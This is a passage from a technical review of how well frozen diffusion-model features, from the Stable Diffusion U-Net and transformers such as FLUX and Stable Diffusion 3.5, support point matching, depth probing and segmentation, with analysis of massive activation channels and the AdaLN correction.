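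Stracke and colleagues trained a copy of the U-Net on clean photographs, without a timestep. Small additional networks translated the copy's features into those of the original U-Net at every noise level, and the training rewarded a close match. This took 400 steps, about half an hour on one graphics processor, and used no depth labels. The copy's features gave better results than the standard ones on depth estimation and the other tasks the researchers tried.

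The improvement shows that a little extra training can raise Stable Diffusion's scores above the original ones. In Probe3D, El Banani and colleagues used timestep 1, which adds almost no noise, because low noise seemed to work best in their tests. But Stracke and colleagues report that an unmodified diffusion model does not give its most useful features on nearly clean images. The gap between Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 in Probe3D's ranking may therefore partly reflect how the researchers extracted Stable Diffusion's features.

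## Why do raw transformer features match points badly?

Gan and colleagues matched points in SPair-71k images using FLUX's activations, in the same way as with Stable Diffusion's. Only 29.9% of the matches were correct, about half of Stable Diffusion's score. FLUX makes better pictures, so it would be odd if its activations held less information about where an animal's ears are.

The main cause was two of FLUX's 3,072 channels. Their values are so large, and so similar across the image, that they largely determine the cosine similarity between any two tokens. When Gan and colleagues passed the same activations through a normalisation step that FLUX already contains, the score rose to 65.3%.

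### One or two enormous channels

Gan and colleagues call an activation massive if it is about 100 times larger than the median magnitude in its feature map. They adapted this definition from work on language models. They ranked each model's channels by average magnitude. The table gives the mean value of some of these channels, with the spread across patches after the ±.

| Channel, by rank | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX |
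|---|---|---|
| Largest | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 40.66 ± 3.99 |
| 2nd | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −31.62 ± 8.50 |
| 10th | −0.18 ± 2.36 | −0.41 ± 3.16 |
| 20th | −0.25 ± 2.07 | 0.49 ± 2.92 |
| Median magnitude of all channels | 0.21 | 0.13 |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the massive channel is always number 676 of 2,432. Its value is about −44.5 in both a patch of sky and a patch of dog, more than 200 times the median. The next-largest channel is only about ten times the median, so this model has just one massive channel. FLUX has two, numbers 154 and 1446. Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α, an earlier text-to-image transformer, show the same pattern, but the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 does not.

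Flow matching does not explain the massive channels. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, also found them in DiT-XL, which Peebles and Xie designed around the classic noising formula. The channels appeared in every layer and at every model size, and emerged before 50,000 training iterations. This suggests that the transformer design causes them, though one U-Net is weak evidence that U-Nets in general lack them.

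Massive channels are easy to confuse with outlier tokens. A massive channel has a much larger magnitude than the other channels in every patch. Outlier tokens, which often appear in transformers that recognise images, are a few patches, usually on plain background, whose vectors have an abnormally large norm.

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion transformers also have outlier tokens. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found that token lengths were nearly uniform. Large text-to-image models had occasional outliers, but these disappeared in the later layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, found outliers in the middle layers. Their main example was a DiT that generates the features of SigLIP 2, a recognition network that has severe outliers itself. But some outliers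 remained in the DiT after they corrected those in SigLIP 2.

Tokens can have nearly equal lengths even when there are massive channels. If every token has about −44.5 in the same channel, that one value makes up most of each token's length. Outlier tokens would be a poor explanation for the score of 29.9%, since a few bad patches would mostly spoil the matches at those patches.

### Where the large values come from

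AdaLN's factor α sets how much each block adds to each channel of the running total z. Gan and colleagues plotted α next to the activations and found that both peaked in the same channels in every DiT they examined. A channel with a large α can gain a lot at every block. *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations in DiTs grow steadily with depth under this kind of addition.

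A large α explains the channel's size better than its uniformity. All patches get the same α, but the block output it multiplies can differ from patch to patch. For channel 676 to stay so close to −44.5 everywhere, the blocks must also produce nearly the same output in that channel for sky and dog. The evidence for α's role is a match between two sets of peaks. A more direct test would be to lower α in channel 676 and see whether the activation shrinks.

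AdaLN computes α from both the timestep and the prompt, so either could affect the size of the massive channels. Gan and colleagues varied the two separately in their study of detail synthesis. In Stable Diffusion 3, the value of the massive channel, number 810, stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the timestep fell towards the clean image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX behaved the same way, as did DiT-XL over the lower half of its timesteps. The size of the massive channel therefore depends on the noise level at which researchers extract the feature, and hardly at all on the prompt.

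*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely reason. It examines six models that generate images from class labels, in which AdaLN computes its parameters from the sum of a timestep embedding and a class embedding. For different ImageNet classes, these summed vectors had an average cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the model. Some of that similarity must come from the timestep embedding, which the classes share. With such similar inputs, AdaLN will tend to produce similar parameters.

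Vectors with a cosine similarity close to 1 can still differ in ways that affect a model's output. Pham and colleagues' vectors are this similar, yet the models generate the right class. Most of the variation between classes is in 15 to 20 of the 1,152 dimensions, and zeroing the eight largest dimensions in one model ruined its images.

### How a shared channel changes the ranking

An illustrative example shows how a constant channel can make the wrong match win. Suppose every token has the same value in one channel, and the square of that value is M = 1,980, roughly the square of 44.5. Let u stand for the query's other channels and v for those of a candidate. The cosine over all the channels is

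cos = (M + u·v) / √((M + ‖u‖²)(M + ‖v‖²))

The query's other channels have a squared length of 220. The table compares the true match with an unrelated token.

| Candidate | Squared length of other channels | Cosine with the query, other channels only | Cosine with the query, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True match | 400 | 0.4 | 0.917 |
| Unrelated token | 100 | 0 | 0.926 |

For the true match, u·v is 0.4 × √220 × √400, or about 119, and the full cosine is 2,099 / √(2,200 × 2,380) = 0.917. For the unrelated token, u·v is zero and the full cosine is 1,980 / √(2,200 × 2,080) = 0.926. The unrelated token scores higher, although all it shares with the query is the channel common to all tokens.

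The shared channel pushes every score towards 1, but this alone would not change the order. The order changes because the two candidates have different lengths. When M is much larger than the other terms,

cos ≈ 1 − ‖u − v‖² / 2M

The search then effectively picks the candidate at the smallest distance from the query, not the one at the smallest angle. The squared distance is about 383 for the true match and 320 for the unrelated token, which is closer only because its vector is short. Researchers use cosine similarity to remove the effect of vector length, but a massive channel brings that effect back. Patches with weak activations in the other channels would tend to attract false matches from across the image.

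### A correction that the network already makes

The attention and feed-forward layers of a DiT operate on ẑ, the running total z after AdaLN has normalised and rescaled it. Gan and colleagues use ẑ instead of z as their features, and call the method DiTF, for Diffusion Transformer Feature. It requires no training, because the scale γ and shift β come from the block's own AdaLN.

Layer normalisation alone does not solve the problem. Its division by the standard deviation scales all of a token's channels by the same factor, which does not change cosine similarity. Gan and colleagues' plots show that the spikes remain after normalisation. γ matters because it can scale each channel differently.

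Suppose that in the example 1 + γ is 0.1 for the shared channel and 1 for the others, and that β is zero. The shared channel's contribution M falls from 1,980 to 19.8. If we ignore the small effect of subtracting the mean, the true match now scores 0.44, well above the unrelated token's 0.12.

For FLUX, the full procedure is as follows:

1. Resize the photograph to 960×960 pixels, encode it and add noise at step 260 of 1,000.
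2. Run the network as far as block 28 of 57 and take the running total z.
3. Compute γ and β with that block's AdaLN and apply them to z.
4. Set the channels that are still too large to zero at every patch, a step that Gan and colleagues call channel discard.

In Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, each block applies AdaLN twice, once before attention and once before the feed-forward layer. Gan and colleagues take the features after the second AdaLN. FLUX's single-stream blocks have only one set of AdaLN parameters, so for FLUX they use the first AdaLN.

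Their ablation adds the repairs to FLUX one at a time. The table gives per-point PCK on SPair-71k at three thresholds and per-image PCK on AP-10K, a dataset of animal photographs.

| Features | SPair-71k, 0.01 | SPair-71k, 0.05 | SPair-71k, 0.10 | AP-10K, same species, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.3 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| With AdaLN | 7.8 | 52.3 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| With AdaLN and channel discard | 8.3 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 62.2 |

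AdaLN accounts for 35.4 of the 37.2 points gained at the usual threshold. Channel discard adds the other 1.8, and it adds 4.0 points at the 0.05 threshold, which requires more precise matches.

These results don't prove that the two massive channels caused the whole deficit, because AdaLN also reweights the other 3,070 channels, which may itself help matching. In Gan and colleagues' pictures of the features, the raw activations mostly follow colour and texture, while the features after AdaLN separate the parts of an object more clearly. The ablation discards channels only after AdaLN. It would have been useful to test FLUX with only channels 154 and 1446 zeroed in the raw features, or with each channel's average subtracted.

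In another experiment, Gan and colleagues changed which inputs AdaLN uses to compute its parameters. The scores are again PCK per point at 0.10 on SPair-71k. PixArt-α computes these parameters from the timestep alone, so it has no results with the prompt as an input.

| Input to AdaLN | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLN not applied | 35.6 | 24.8 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
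| Prompt only | – | 17.9 | 36.8 | 20.3 |
| Timestep only | 55.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
| Timestep and prompt | – | 54.9 | 58.3 | 63.6 |

The timestep provides nearly all of the benefit, as expected if it also controls the size of the massive channels. The prompt adds 0.3 points or less for the Stable Diffusion models and 2.7 for FLUX. With only the prompt, AdaLN makes matching worse than no AdaLN, probably because these models always receive a timestep in training and their parameters make little sense without one. FLUX scores 63.6 with both inputs but 65.3 for what appears to be the same step in the other ablation, so differences of a point or two between the tables mean little.

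The recipe has some independent support. Choi (2026) used it on FLUX.1-dev as the baseline for a new method in *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence*. The baseline's per-image scores on SPair-71k were 49.5 at a threshold of 0.05 and 61.1 at 0.10, while Gan and colleagues report 49.3 and 64.0. Choi's baseline scores on AP-10K are identical to theirs in all nine columns, so they are probably not new measurements.

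### Why a trained probe is less affected

Unlike cosine matching, a linear probe can give channel 676 a weight of zero. Even if the weight isn't zero, a channel with the same value everywhere only adds a constant to the prediction. A probe without a constant term, like the depth probe of Chen and colleagues, could even use such a channel as its constant term.

A linear probe can also reproduce most of AdaLN by itself. For a probe with weights w, the output on the corrected features is

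w·ẑ = Σ w_i (1 + γ_i)(z_i − μ)/σ + Σ w_i β_i

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's channels. At a fixed timestep and prompt, γ and β are the same for every token in every image. A probe on the raw features can learn the products w_i(1 + γ_i) as its weights and the last sum as its constant term. It can absorb μ too, because an average of the channels is itself a linear function of them.

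The probe cannot absorb the division by σ, because σ differs from token to token. In the example, σ is only 7% larger for the true match than for the unrelated token, because the shared channel dominates both. σ probably varies more in FLUX, whose massive channels are less uniform. A single probe also cannot absorb γ and β across several noise levels, because they change with the timestep.

In theory, then, AdaLN should help a trained probe much less than it helps cosine matching, and the available evidence partly supports this. Gan and colleagues trained a segmentation head on FLUX features to label every pixel in ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. When they tested at several image sizes, AdaLN raised the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes (mIoU), from 44.8% to 54.8%. This relative gain is much smaller than in point matching, where AdaLN more than doubled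 the score.

A ten-point gap is still larger than one would expect if σ were the only obstacle. Part of it may come from training. Gradient descent works poorly when one input is hundreds of times larger than the rest, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages reliance on small channels. The gap also varies between experiments. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.2% for features without the correction, only 3.6 points below the result for DiTF.

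A poor matching score on raw transformer features is therefore weak evidence that they lack the information needed to match points. It shows that cosine similarity cannot extract that information in its current form. A trained probe may still recover it from the same activations, and cosine similarity may work one operation later in the same block.

### Do the massive channels carry spatial information?

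Channel discard assumes that zeroing the largest channels loses nothing useful. Gan and colleagues justified this by arguing that massive channels contain little local information, because their values vary little relative to their mean. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, channel 676 has a spread of only 0.50 around a mean of −44.51.

The size of a channel's spread relative to its mean matters for cosine similarity, but not for how much information the channel holds, because subtracting the mean leaves the pattern across the image unchanged. In absolute terms, the two massive channels of FLUX vary more from patch to patch than its 10th and 20th channels, with spreads of 3.99 and 8.50 compared with 3.16 and 2.92. Channel 676 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 varies less than the ordinary channels in the table, but even a small variation could follow the outline of an object.

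In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, Gan and colleagues revised the earlier view. When they displayed massive channels as images, they saw structured maps rather than uniform grey, and they argued that one should not simply discard these channels. Their new method, MREP, keeps the patterns without the large values:

1. It selects the massive channels from a small set of sample images, by comparing each channel's average magnitude with the median.
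2. It applies AdaLN to all the channels, as DiTF does, and normalises the result across the positions in the image.
3. It takes the massive channels from the raw features and normalises each one across the positions, so that only its relative pattern remains.
4. It appends these maps to the AdaLN features as extra channels.

On SPair-71k, MREP scored 64.7 per image. It scored 64.4 without the extra maps and 63.8 with unnormalised maps. The 64.0 listed for "Raw DiTF" in the same table is the score of the finished DiTF features. The features without any correction scored 29.9.

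The maps therefore add only 0.3 points in matching and 0.6 in segmentation. This weakly supports the idea that they contain much useful information, but the test isn't sensitive. If MREP appends only the two massive channels of FLUX, they are two out of 3,074 channels, and after normalisation they can have little influence on cosine similarity.

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, tested the massive channels on their own. They generated images from 1,600 prompts and, at the last denoising step, kept only the 12 image-token channels with the largest average values. They then clustered the patches into two groups using these 12 channels. They treated the group with stronger activations as the main subject and compared its outline with a mask from BiRefNet, a segmentation network.

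With the largest channels, the mIoU between the two masks reached about 0.5 at layer 10 of FLUX.2-klein, a newer and faster relative of FLUX.1. With the 12 smallest channels it stayed near 0.2 at every layer, and 12 random channels gave results in between. The largest channels also did best in the four other models, though at very different depths. So the large channels contain a rough map of the subject.

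This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Turri and colleagues define massive activations more broadly. They count the 12 largest channels in every layer, regardless of size. By the 100-times-median rule, Stable Diffusion 3.5 has one massive channel and FLUX.1 has two, so most of the 12 would not qualify. Some or all of the spatial pattern could come from the channels that don't qualify. Repeating the clustering with only channels 154 and 1446 of FLUX.1 would help settle this.

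The two groups also tested for different kinds of information. Turri and colleagues acknowledge that their masks separate the subject from the background but do not distinguish the parts within it. Matching points in SPair-71k requires finding a particular part, such as a dog's left ear, and a map that is bright over the whole dog doesn't show where the ear is. Massive channels may well contain a useful outline of the subject and still help little with point matching.

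## Do transformer features match points as well as U-Net features?

Whether transformer features match points as well as U-Net features depends on the kind of matching. On SPair-71k, which tests matching like parts on different objects, the corrected features of FLUX score 67.1 and those of Stable Diffusion's U-Net score 57.7. The U-Net does better when two images show the same surface from different viewpoints. The results are close for matching between video frames, where a different U-Net scores highest.

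### How the U-Net matches points

In DIFT, Tang and colleagues add noise to two photographs and compare their Stable Diffusion 2.1 features by cosine similarity, without training for the task. They chose the layer and noise level by a separate grid search for each kind of matching.

| Task | Input | Step, out of 1,000 | Decoder block, out of 4 | Feature grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like parts (SPair-71k) | 768×768 | 261 | 2nd | 48×48 |
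| Two views of a surface (HPatches) | 768×768 | 0 | 3rd | 96×96 |
| Video frames (DAVIS) | 480p frames | 51 | 3rd | 1/8 of the frame |

Semantic matching works best with moderate noise and a coarse layer, while geometric matching works best with almost no noise and a finer layer. Tang and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the clean image that the U-Net predicts at each noise level. As noise increases, the predicted image loses texture first, and its overall structure becomes distorted only at very high noise. Geometric matching can use texture as well as structure because two photographs of the same wall share both, but semantic matching has to rely on structure because two different dogs don't share texture.

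DIFT's matching score depends on the prompt and the number of noise samples. Its prompt names the object, as in "a photo of a cat". PCK over all points falls from 59.5 to 57.6 with an empty prompt, or to 57.9 with one noise sample instead of eight. The autoencoder's features score about a tenth of what the U-Net's do, so the denoising network makes the matching information accessible.

Training data doesn't explain the result either. OpenCLIP was trained on the same LAION collection as Stable Diffusion and scores 41.4. ADM, a U-Net that generates pixels directly, and DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, were trained on the same ImageNet pictures, but ADM scores 52.0 and DINO scores 36.7.

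### Different errors, and the problem of left and right

*A Tale of Two Features* (2023) compared DINOv2 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on SPair-71k and found similar scores, 55.6 for DINOv2 and 57.2 for Stable Diffusion, but different mistakes. Both networks matched the same 39.7% of points correctly, while only Stable Diffusion was right on another 15.3% and only DINOv2 on another 15.8%. Always choosing the correct match when either network found one would therefore give a score of about 71%.

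A simple combination gets part of the way. It scales each network's feature vector to length one and joins the two vectors end to end with equal weight. The cosine similarity of the joined vectors is then

cos(joined) = ½ · cos(Stable Diffusion) + ½ · cos(DINOv2)

so a candidate has to look reasonable to both networks to win. This raised the score to 64.0.

Stable Diffusion's matches are also smoother: neighbouring points in one picture tend to land near each other in the other. On a dataset with a labelled match for every pixel, the average difference between neighbouring displacements was 5.90 for Stable Diffusion, 10.15 for DINOv2 and 3.40 for the true matches. Stable Diffusion did much better than DINOv2 on televisions, whose corners look alike and differ mainly in position (53.3 against 24.2), but worse on people (55.0 against 68.2).

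DIFT and DINOv2 both confuse left and right. *Telling Left from Right* (Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) separates out the points where the second picture shows another part of the same type, such as a right paw when the query is a left paw. On these points, which make up 59.6% of those in SPair-71k, DIFT's per-image score falls from 52.9 to 42.5 and DINOv2's from 53.9 to 42.0.

Yet Stable Diffusion's features do contain information about which way an animal faces. Zhang and colleagues compared 100 pictures of cats with generated pictures of cats in known poses and took the pose with the closest features. This distinguished left-facing cats from right-facing ones 95.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion's features and 63.8% with DINOv2's. They used this pose information to improve matching by comparing the first picture and altered copies of it, such as a mirror image, with the second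 picture and keeping whichever version was closest overall. Together with a finer search around each match, this raised the combined features' score from 59.9 to 65.4 per image. The method requires a list of which keypoints form left-right pairs, because mirroring a picture turns a left paw into a right one.

Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, found that left-right swaps account for 32.0% of DINOv2's errors on SPair-71k. Wang isolated the component of each feature that changes sign when the photograph is mirrored, since only this component can separate left from right on average. For DINOv2, it picked the correct part 70.66% of the time. A rule that used only a point's horizontal position within the object's box did almost as well, at 70.26%. DINOv2's component was right 86.66% of the time when position favoured the correct part, but only 19.63% of the time when position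 favoured the wrong part. DINOv2's apparent sense of left and right therefore largely reflects where things are in the picture. El Banani and colleagues suspected something similar of Stable Diffusion.

### Transformers on like parts

The transformer scores below come from Gan and colleagues, with AdaLN and channel discard applied. Papers usually quote per-point scores, but they average them in two different ways. DIFT's 57.7 is a mean over categories, while DINOv2's 55.6 apparently pools all the points. The table therefore also gives the mean of the 18 published category scores where they are available.

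| Features | Quoted per-point score, 0.10 | Mean of categories, 0.10 | Per image, 0.01 | Per image, 0.05 | Per image, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFT (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 57.7 | 57.7 | 7.2 | 39.7 | 52.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 57.2 | 56.1 | – | – | – |
| DINOv2 | 55.6 | 56.2 | 6.3 | 38.4 | 53.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 64.6 | – | 7.9 | 48.1 | 61.2 |
| FLUX | 67.1 | 67.0 | 8.3 | 49.3 | 64.0 |

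FLUX leads DIFT by about nine points when scores are averaged over categories and by 11 when they are averaged over images. Choi's baseline with the same recipe scored 61.1 averaged over images, which would still be eight points ahead of DIFT.

Higher resolution is unlikely to explain the nine-point lead, although the transformers received 960-pixel images and DIFT 768-pixel ones, which gave FLUX a 60×60 grid against DIFT's 48×48. *A Tale of Two Features* also used 960-pixel images and a 60×60 grid, and its U-Net scored only 57.2. This isn't a clean test of resolution, because its U-Net set-up differs from DIFT's in model version, layers and prompt.

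FLUX's lead shrinks to only 1.1 points at the strictest threshold, 0.01, where a match on an object 200 pixels long must be within two pixels of the true location. Even with its finer grid, FLUX is better at finding the right part of an object than at placing the match exactly.

The gains are also uneven across categories. FLUX beats DIFT by 28 points on people, 18 on motorbikes and 14 on dogs, where DINOv2 also beats DIFT. FLUX falls behind DIFT on trains (66.0 against 71.1) and televisions (60.3 against 63.4), which *A Tale of Two Features* lists among the categories where spatial information is critical. Stable Diffusion 3.5 does better than FLUX on both, so the weakness may be specific to FLUX.

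A transformer does not guarantee a lead. In the experiment that varied the inputs to AdaLN, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 scored slightly below DIFT. The two better models are the two largest:

| Model | Blocks | Channels per token | PCK per point, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 28 | 1,152 | 55.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24 | 1,536 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38 | 2,432 | 58.3 |
| FLUX | 57 | 3,072 | 63.6 |

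These scores are for one correction step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 reaches 64.6 with the full method, so the smaller models might improve too. The four models were also trained on different data. Still, model size and training are at least as plausible explanations for FLUX's lead as the change from U-Net to transformer.

How a transformer's blocks are connected also affects how well its features match points. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, started from a DiT divided into an encoder and a decoder. They removed the residual connections inside the encoder, so that early features no longer passed through each block unchanged, and instead sent the output of every encoder block to the decoder. They trained both versions on ImageNet for 80 epochs, and the altered network did better overall on semantic correspondence and three other recognition tasks, with fewer encoder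 blocks. A standard DiT's matching score is therefore not the best a transformer can achieve.

### Matching across species

SPair-71k pairs objects of the same category. Zhang and colleagues built a harder benchmark from AP-10K, whose pictures of 54 animal species all have the same 17 keypoints. Some of its pairs show two species of one family, and others show animals of different families. These are the per-image scores at a threshold of 0.10:

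| Features | Same species | Different species | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFT | 50.3 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| DINOv2 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 47.9 |
| FLUX | 62.2 | 61.7 | 48.9 |
| FLUX with MREP | 63.0 | 62.5 | 49.6 |

Here FLUX leads the U-Net by 12 to 16 points but DINOv2 by only one to four. Gan and colleagues conclude that their features are more robust across categories than those of DINOv2 and DIFT. This is true across species within a family, where FLUX scores only half a point lower than it does within a species. Across families, however, it loses 13.3 points, nearly the same as DINOv2, which loses 13.5. MREP, a later method by Gan and colleagues that keeps the pattern of the massive channels, adds less than a point in each column.

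### The PF-Pascal scores

PF-Pascal is an older and easier benchmark, with pairs of objects in similar poses. FLUX's scores on it are surprisingly high.

| Features | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| DIFT | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2 | 63.0 | 79.2 |
| Best supervised method of Zhang and colleagues | 85.9 | 95.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.5 | 95.2 |
| FLUX | 89.5 | 95.8 |

Gan and colleagues say they follow Zhang and colleagues, who average over images and base the threshold on the size of the whole image, so their stated convention matches that of the baselines. But FLUX's lead over DIFT at 0.05 is 23.5 points, compared with 9.6 on SPair-71k. FLUX, which was not trained on labelled points, also beats a network that was. That network should have had an advantage, because Tang and colleagues found that 302 of the 506 test images also appear in PF-Pascal's training set.

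An unreported difference in the evaluation seems more likely than a real jump of this size on only one dataset. Published scores differ even for DIFT. Tang and colleagues report 69.4 and 84.6, while Zhang and colleagues report 66.0 and 81.1. SPair-71k and AP-10K are a safer basis for comparing the networks.

### Two views of the same surface

HPatches tests geometric matching on image sequences in which either the camera moves or only the lighting changes. A separate detector, SuperPoint, proposes up to 1,000 distinctive points in each image. Points in two images are matched only if their features are each other's nearest neighbours. The table gives homography accuracy, the percentage of image pairs aligned to within 1, 3 or 5 pixels.

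| Features | Viewpoint: 1 px | 3 px | 5 px | Lighting: 1 px | 3 px | 5 px | All: 1 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFT (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 30.4 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 61.9 | 92.3 | 98.1 | 45.6 |
| DIFT (ADM) | 26.4 | 57.5 | 74.3 | 62.3 | 90.0 | 96.2 | 43.7 |
| DINO | 21.4 | 50.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 | 90.8 | 97.3 | 38.9 |
| FLUX | 22.0 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 41.9 |

Gan and colleagues call FLUX's overall average of 41.9 comparable to DIFT's 45.6, but FLUX's results differ with camera motion. With a fixed camera, FLUX is level with the U-Nets at 1 pixel, but with a moving camera it does no better than DINO, and at 5 pixels it has the lowest score in the table.

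The scores also suggest that FLUX and DIFT were tested on different sets of pairs. HPatches has 59 viewpoint sequences with five pairs each, or 295 pairs. FLUX's viewpoint scores correspond to 65, 150 and 187 of these. DIFT's scores don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 295, but they fit 85, 159 and 194 out of 280. A total of 280 matches the common practice of leaving out eight sequences with very large images, three of which are viewpoint sequences. Large images are harder because the error limit is a fixed number of pixels.

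If FLUX failed on every extra pair at the 1-pixel limit, its overall score on the smaller set would be 243 out of 540, or 45.0%, almost equal to DIFT's 45.6%. Its viewpoint score would still be 65 out of 280, or 23.2%, compared with DIFT's 30.4%. The extra pairs may therefore explain the overall gap, but not most of the viewpoint gap.

### Why FLUX could lead on one task and trail on the other

For semantic matching, layer and noise level are an unlikely explanation, because both groups searched for good settings on SPair-71k. They chose nearly the same step number, 260 for FLUX and 261 for DIFT, but these steps correspond to different amounts of noise. If step 260 means t = 0.26 on the straight line between image and noise, FLUX's noise-to-image ratio is about 0.35. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the ratio at step 261 is about 0.72. This difference probably matters little, since both groups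 report good scores over a wide range of steps.

Flow matching probably doesn't explain FLUX's lead either. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained nearly identical DiTs with the classic noising formula and with flow matching's straight-line path, then matched points on SPair-71k at equal noise-to-image ratios. The noising path made only a slight difference. The prediction target and the loss weighting across noise levels mattered more. The remaining possible reasons for FLUX's lead are model size, training data, the prediction target and the architecture, and the published comparisons change all of them at once.

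Differences in settings are a serious problem for the comparison on geometric matching. For HPatches, DIFT switches to a finer layer and adds almost no noise, and Tang and colleagues show that accuracy falls as noise increases. Gan and colleagues report their settings only for semantic matching. If they used the same settings on HPatches, FLUX had a noisier input and a coarser grid than DIFT, and its layer was chosen for a different task.

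The choice of layer could matter a good deal. In Meng and colleagues' DiTs, a linear map predicted the clean latent increasingly accurately towards the end of the network, but it predicted DINOv2's features best at about the same depth where the matching score on SPair-71k peaked. The best block for matching the ears of two dogs is therefore probably not the one that preserves the most detail about a particular wall. A later block of FLUX might do better on HPatches.

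The effect of patch size is harder to judge. FLUX's patches cover 16×16 pixels of its input, so a 960-pixel image gives a 60×60 grid, while DIFT has 96×96 positions for the same image. Two of SuperPoint's candidate points are more likely to share a patch on FLUX's coarser grid. But a finer grid is not enough by itself, since ADM had a 384×384 grid and still scored lower than Stable Diffusion at the 1-pixel limit under viewpoint change.

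The results with a fixed camera fit the patch explanation. When only the light changes, each patch covers the same part of the scene in both images. When the camera moves, the patch boundaries cut the surface differently, which could change the features. However, the same pattern would appear if the features partly encode position in the frame, because this would help matching when the camera is fixed and hurt it when the camera moves. Shifting one image in small steps would distinguish the two explanations. Matching should be worst at a shift of half a patch and recover at a whole patch if patch boundaries are the problem, but get steadily worse as the shift grows if position is.

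The evidence so far is not enough to separate the effects of patch size, layer, noise level and position in FLUX. A simple first step would be to test FLUX on HPatches with almost no noise, using features from several blocks.

### Matching between video frames

DAVIS tests how well a method tracks objects through a video, given their outlines in the first frame. Each patch of a new frame takes its label from the most similar patches within a limited distance in earlier frames. The score is the average of two measures, the overlap between the predicted and true regions and the accuracy of the predicted contours.

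| Features | DAVIS score |
|---|---|
| DIFT (ADM) | 75.7 |
| FLUX | 72.2 |
| DINO | 71.4 |
| DIFT (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 70.0 |

Gan and colleagues compare FLUX only with the Stable Diffusion version of DIFT, which FLUX beats by 2.2 points. ADM, an older U-Net trained on ImageNet, scores 3.5 points higher than FLUX. Like geometric matching, the task follows one object, but little changes between frames and the search is local, so FLUX's weakness with large viewpoint changes may not affect the score. The score also depends on how many earlier frames and candidate patches the method uses, which Tang and colleagues set separately for each network, so a two-point lead is too small to credit to the architecture.

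These image models process each frame separately. Video diffusion transformers process the frames together, and each patch attends to the patches of all other frames. To keep a generated dog looking like the same dog, the network has to link the dog's parts across frames, and the attention weights show those links directly.

*Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) introduces DiffTrack, which measures how well each layer's features and attention link the same point across frames at each denoising step. The videos are generated from prompts, and automatically estimated point tracks serve as labels. DiffTrack can also track a point by following the point's attention from one frame to the next. On zero-shot point tracking, it outperformed existing vision foundation models and self-supervised video models.

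DiffTrack's result does not show how a video transformer's features would compare with DIFT's on separate photographs. The transformer processes both frames together and can use the motion between them, whereas DIFT computes each image's features separately. The estimated tracks also limit the analysis, since the tracker's errors lower the transformer's measured accuracy.

### Newer models

Research on FLUX.2 has moved towards training the network for matching. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) presents FreeMatching, which starts from the weights of FLUX.2-klein-base-4B. FLUX's frozen autoencoder turns both images into tokens, and the method adds DINOv3 features to each token. The transformer processes the two images as one sequence, much as a video model processes frames. A decoder predicts a match for every position and marks which areas are visible in both images.

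The developers trained the transformer on labelled matches and got better results when they combined the generator's weights with DINOv3's features. These results show that an image generator can be a useful starting point for a matching system. But the training changed the transformer's weights, so the results don't measure how well the original FLUX.2 features match points.

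## Can depth, surface direction and saliency be read from transformer features?

No one appears to have published a version of Chen and colleagues' U-Net experiment for text-to-image transformers, fitting a linear probe for depth, surface direction or the salient object to the frozen activations of PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or Qwen-Image. The available evidence is indirect and comes from a linear depth probe on a transformer that generates driving videos, more powerful readouts on other transformers, and image generators retrained to output depth maps. These results make it likely that large diffusion transformers contain plenty of depth information, but they don't settle whether a single linear map can read it as easily as it can from a U-Net. The evidence on surface direction and saliency is even weaker.

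### Probes that come close

The missing experiment would not be hard, since linear depth probes are routine for networks that recognise images. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, fits a linear map to frozen patch features on NYUv2 and on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) also uses a single linear layer, and reports an RMSE of 0.350 on NYUv2 for the video network V-JEPA 2.1. The best network in its comparison does about 15% better.

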